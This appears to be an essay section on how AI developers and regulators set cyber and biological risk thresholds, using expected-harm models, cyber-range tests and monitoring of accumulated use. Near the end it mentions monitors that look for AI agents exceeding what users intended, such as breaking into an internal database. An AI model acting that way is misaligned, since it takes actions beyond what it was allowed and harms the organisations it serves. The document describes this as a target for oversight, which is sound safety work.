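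Anthropic once planned to set a capability threshold for cyber risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, its May 2025 policy said that cyber capabilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. The company still restricts its models in this area, and its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that Claude Fable 5 has additional safeguards for cyber and biological risks. But because the policy has no cyber threshold, outsiders can't identify a level of cyber capability at which Anthropic has promised to act.

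OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to meet the company's highest cyber threshold. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, says that OpenAI set the threshold before deciding what to do when a model crossed it. By September, OpenAI had decided that Astra needed stronger safeguards. A threshold therefore needs a defined response as well as a capability level set in advance.

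### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not specify a probability. Two developers could therefore agree on the size of a possible disaster but disagree by a factor of a thousand about its likelihood, and the law provides no figure for deciding whose model needs more protection.

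The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to model each systemic risk, estimate its probability and severity, and define measurable risk tiers based on capability. They may also include risk estimates in the tiers. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts have not agreed on a definition. A developer could presumably argue that a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a structured discussion among experts qualifies.

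Another gap in enforcement, according to Anterola and colleagues, is that SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for setting a weaker threshold than its competitors. They worry that this encourages a race to the bottom, since a company with strict thresholds may lose business to one with looser thresholds while both claim to have met similar commitments.

### Attempts, success and harm

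Anterola and colleagues translate the companies' thresholds into expected harm to make them comparable. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, as SaferAI does. They calculate this figure with and without AI, then add up the differences across all types of attack to get the harm that AI adds. They multiply this total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's service, less than 1 for access limited to trusted users, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download and modify the model. Whether a capability is acceptable can therefore depend on how the model is released.

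The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each required stage, given success at all the earlier ones. In this invented example, an attempt has three stages, and the third is very difficult:

| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.25% |
| A becomes certain | 100% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| A and B become certain | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
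| Only C improves | 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| All three improve | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A gain of 50 percentage points at stage A raises the chance of finishing by only a quarter of a point, while a gain of nine points at stage C raises it by more than two. As long as the success rate at C stays at 1 per cent, the chance of finishing cannot exceed 1 per cent, however good the help with A and B becomes. A developer that tested only the first two stages would find large gains that barely raise the chance of finishing.

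These gains could still matter later. If C rises from 1 to 10 per cent while A and B remain at 50 per cent, the chance of finishing rises by 2.25 percentage points. If A and B are already certain, the same improvement adds nine points, so an observer who dismissed the earlier gains as harmless would underestimate the effect of improving C. This is probably the best argument for tracking progress on parts of a task before anyone can finish it, although it only works if the observer knows which parts are still missing.

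Multiplying the success probabilities of all the stages gives too low a figure if an attacker can replace one stage with another. Anterola and colleagues combine such alternatives with the same OR formula that fault-tree analysts use. Suppose stages A and B each succeed half the time, and there are two independent ways to complete stage C, each with a 30 per cent chance. The OR formula gives 51 per cent for stage C and about 13 per cent for the whole attempt. Treating both routes as required and multiplying all four numbers would give about 2 per cent, while counting only one route would give 7.5 per cent. If the two routes tend to fail together, the true figure lies between 7.5 and 13 per cent.

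The product may also be too low because of the source of its numbers. For the main type of attack, Anterola and colleagues took them from SaferAI's model of ransom attacks on small companies, in which experts estimated the chance of success at each stage assuming success only at the previous one. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages.

### From $500 billion to a yes-or-no test

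To estimate total harm, Anterola and colleagues start from a figure of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, but many victims don't report, so a threshold based on reports alone would rest on far too low an estimate of the harm.

They then calculate that a developer would have to cut the exposure of a model like Claude Mythos Preview to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep the harm it adds below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. Even if worldwide cybercrime cost only $100 billion, the same calculation would give about $13 billion, so public access would still exceed the $1 billion limit.

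It does depend on other numbers that the researchers chose and describe as illustrations, including how much AI increases attacks and how well restricted access works. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison with $1 billion is loose, because SB 53 refers to a single incident. A thousand attacks in a year that each cost $1 million would add up to $1 billion, but none would come close to meeting the law's definition.

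Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold with several levels of cyber capability, which doesn't rely on the dollar figures. A model would reach the lowest level if it completed all of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, even once with a budget of 100 million tokens. Reaching that level would trigger stronger safeguards but would not decide whether the company could release the model. Higher levels would separately measure finding unknown flaws and attacking well-defended targets, because models improve at finding flaws and exploiting them at different rates.

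They prefer "any completion" to a figure such as 5 per cent because a specific percentage is harder to defend. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so the first completion marked a clear change. But this threshold gives no advance warning, because a model that regularly stopped one step short would not trigger it.

One lucky attempt can satisfy Anterola and colleagues' statistical rule, which they want to avoid. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, this happens whenever a model completes the range at least once. After one completion in ten attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. To prevent this, they would have to require the lower end to exceed some small positive number and justify that number.

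Testers can also make the opposite error and miss a capability the model has. A model that completes the range 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row and about a 4 per cent chance of failing 30 in a row. Anterola and colleagues rightly insist that testers fix the number of attempts in advance, but a company that could choose the number could stay under the threshold more easily by choosing a small one.

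The strongest models already exceed this lowest level, but it could still apply to models that are catching up. Independent testers can run the range, but they can't check a company's claims about restricted access without seeing its records. Anterola and colleagues therefore call the threshold verifiable but not yet enforceable.

### The missing numbers for biology

For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but propose no threshold, because they consider the evidence too thin to support one. They use the exercise to identify what researchers still need to find out. SaferAI's researchers had expected this shortage of evidence.

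Comparing biological risk with cyber risk makes the decision easy to understand. Companies suffer cyberattacks every day, so analysts can at least estimate how many there are and what they cost. Researchers can also simulate a whole attack repeatedly. Biological attacks are rare, and nobody can safely or ethically rehearse one from start to finish. The trials with novices tested only separate exercises.

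An older model still helps to explain how such a risk might change. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked whether many people with few resources or a few powerful actors pose the greater biological risk. They assumed that an actor must complete N independent steps, that more powerful actors are more likely to complete each one, and that powerful actors are much rarer. If an actor with power x completes each step with probability p(x), then

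chance of completing all N steps = p(x)ᴺ.

Suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 10 per cent chance at every step of a difficult task, and one professional has a 90 per cent chance. With four steps, the amateurs produce 0.1 successes on average and the professional 0.66. Removing one step raises the amateurs' average to one success and the professional's to 0.73. The professional gains little, but a success is now more likely to come from the amateurs.

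Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. When a chain is long, whoever completes it is probably a powerful actor, but shorter chains favour weak actors, who are more numerous. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do. An AI system that took over a whole step could therefore change which actors a defender should worry about, as well as how much. This supports having separate thresholds for beginners and for well-funded teams, as Anthropic does. The model can't be used to set those thresholds, because its curves are assumptions and it includes no data on real attempts.

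*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, tries to connect test results to estimates of harm. It uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how much harm might follow if an AI system gave many more people a dangerous capability. As a harmless example, suppose a test suggests that a chatbot would let another 10,000 people open a certain type of safe. If one in 1,000 of them wanted to rob one each year, and one in ten of those succeeded, there would be one extra robbery a year. If the share who wanted to were ten times higher or lower, there would be ten a year or one every ten years. The test improves only the estimate of how many people could open the safe, so the result could still be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

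### Whether to limit capability or risk

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A capability threshold describes an ability that a model must not have unless extra safeguards are in place. A risk threshold limits the risk of harm directly. For example, it might prohibit a model from adding more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a given amount.

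They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about capabilities mainly for the harm they could lead to. A chatbot that teaches sailing creates no danger for a child in a desert town, but it might for Nora. A risk threshold can account for such differences, and for safeguards, defenders and the number of users. It also lets a company compare different kinds of danger and notice if it is spending heavily on a smaller one.

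The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably enough. For example, SaferAI's human and simulated experts gave very different estimates for the same attack. A company that wanted to release a model might choose the more convenient estimate without being dishonest. A capability test leaves less room for this, and an outsider can repeat it.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. They think risk estimates should play a more direct role if the estimates become more reliable. They also think governments have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but SB 53 and the EU Code largely leave that decision to companies. Anterola and colleagues follow the same advice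 by using expected harm to explain why a capability matters and a test on a range to decide when safeguards apply.

Capability thresholds are harder to measure in practice than this division suggests. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that testers would warn of the danger before a model trained with six times as much effective computing power could cross a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains in its account of the policy's history that its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold, and it dropped the fixed margin in 2024. In February 2026 it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. The current policy gives no detailed list of tests that would show a model has crossed a threshold.

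This experience matters for coverage because the safety margin was meant to measure how far a model was from a dangerous capability. Anthropic couldn't measure that distance reliably, even though it could test its own model as often as it liked. An observer trying to estimate coverage from a stranger's requests has much less evidence.

### Thresholds on accumulated use

All the thresholds above apply to models. A threshold on accumulated use requires records of what each user, organisation or AI agent has done. The reason for keeping such records, according to Anthropic's data retention policy, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

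Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days on every platform. The change affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, since the company already kept data from ordinary consumer accounts. Automated systems search the records for patterns of misuse. A small group of approved employees can read a conversation only if the systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks them to. The company records every such access and normally deletes the data when the retention period ends.

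Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. They told Anthropic they would have to change their contracts and notify their own clients that another company was holding sensitive data. Some handle legal advice or reports on the safety of medicines, which only certain people may read. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer stores the records and controls the encryption keys. Automated systems still examine a moving window of past activity, but they send any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

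*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the alternative entered public testing in November. The warnings don't include the requests or answers, and employees of Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the stored conversations. The system also looks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. A record of accumulated activity can therefore help an organisation watch its own agents as well as its employees.

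Sending warnings to the customer works well if the danger comes from a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a misbehaving agent, because the organisation has good reason to stop it, but less well if the organisation itself is the danger. Anthropic limits the arrangement to eligible customers, which presumably reduces this risk but also means that it relies partly on its choice of customers, and not only on the capability threshold, to limit risk.

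These documents describe no fixed level of accumulated activity at which someone must act. A company may have good reasons to keep such details secret. But while outsiders can check whether a model completed a range, they have no comparable way to check whether a developer should have taken action against a user.

Longer records would make it easier to see how someone's activity develops, but they would expose more private conversations to a leak, an error or a court order. Monitoring also costs money. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards pay their cloud provider to store the records.

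A threshold on coverage could burden legitimate researchers. A scientist who studies dangerous diseases needs much of the knowledge that a developer doesn't want a malicious user to have, and may ask about it every day. The threshold would flag this scientist long before it flagged a malicious beginner. Because malicious users are rare, most people flagged would be innocent even if the monitor were accurate.

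Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from some automated blocks for trusted users. This lets a developer judge researchers by who they are and what they work on, rather than by how much they know. But checking users takes time, and it probably favours scientists at well-known universities over students, independent researchers and people in countries where the developer has few contacts. Some researchers may also avoid useful questions because they fear having their account flagged, and a developer that measures only the misuse it prevents will not notice the lost research.
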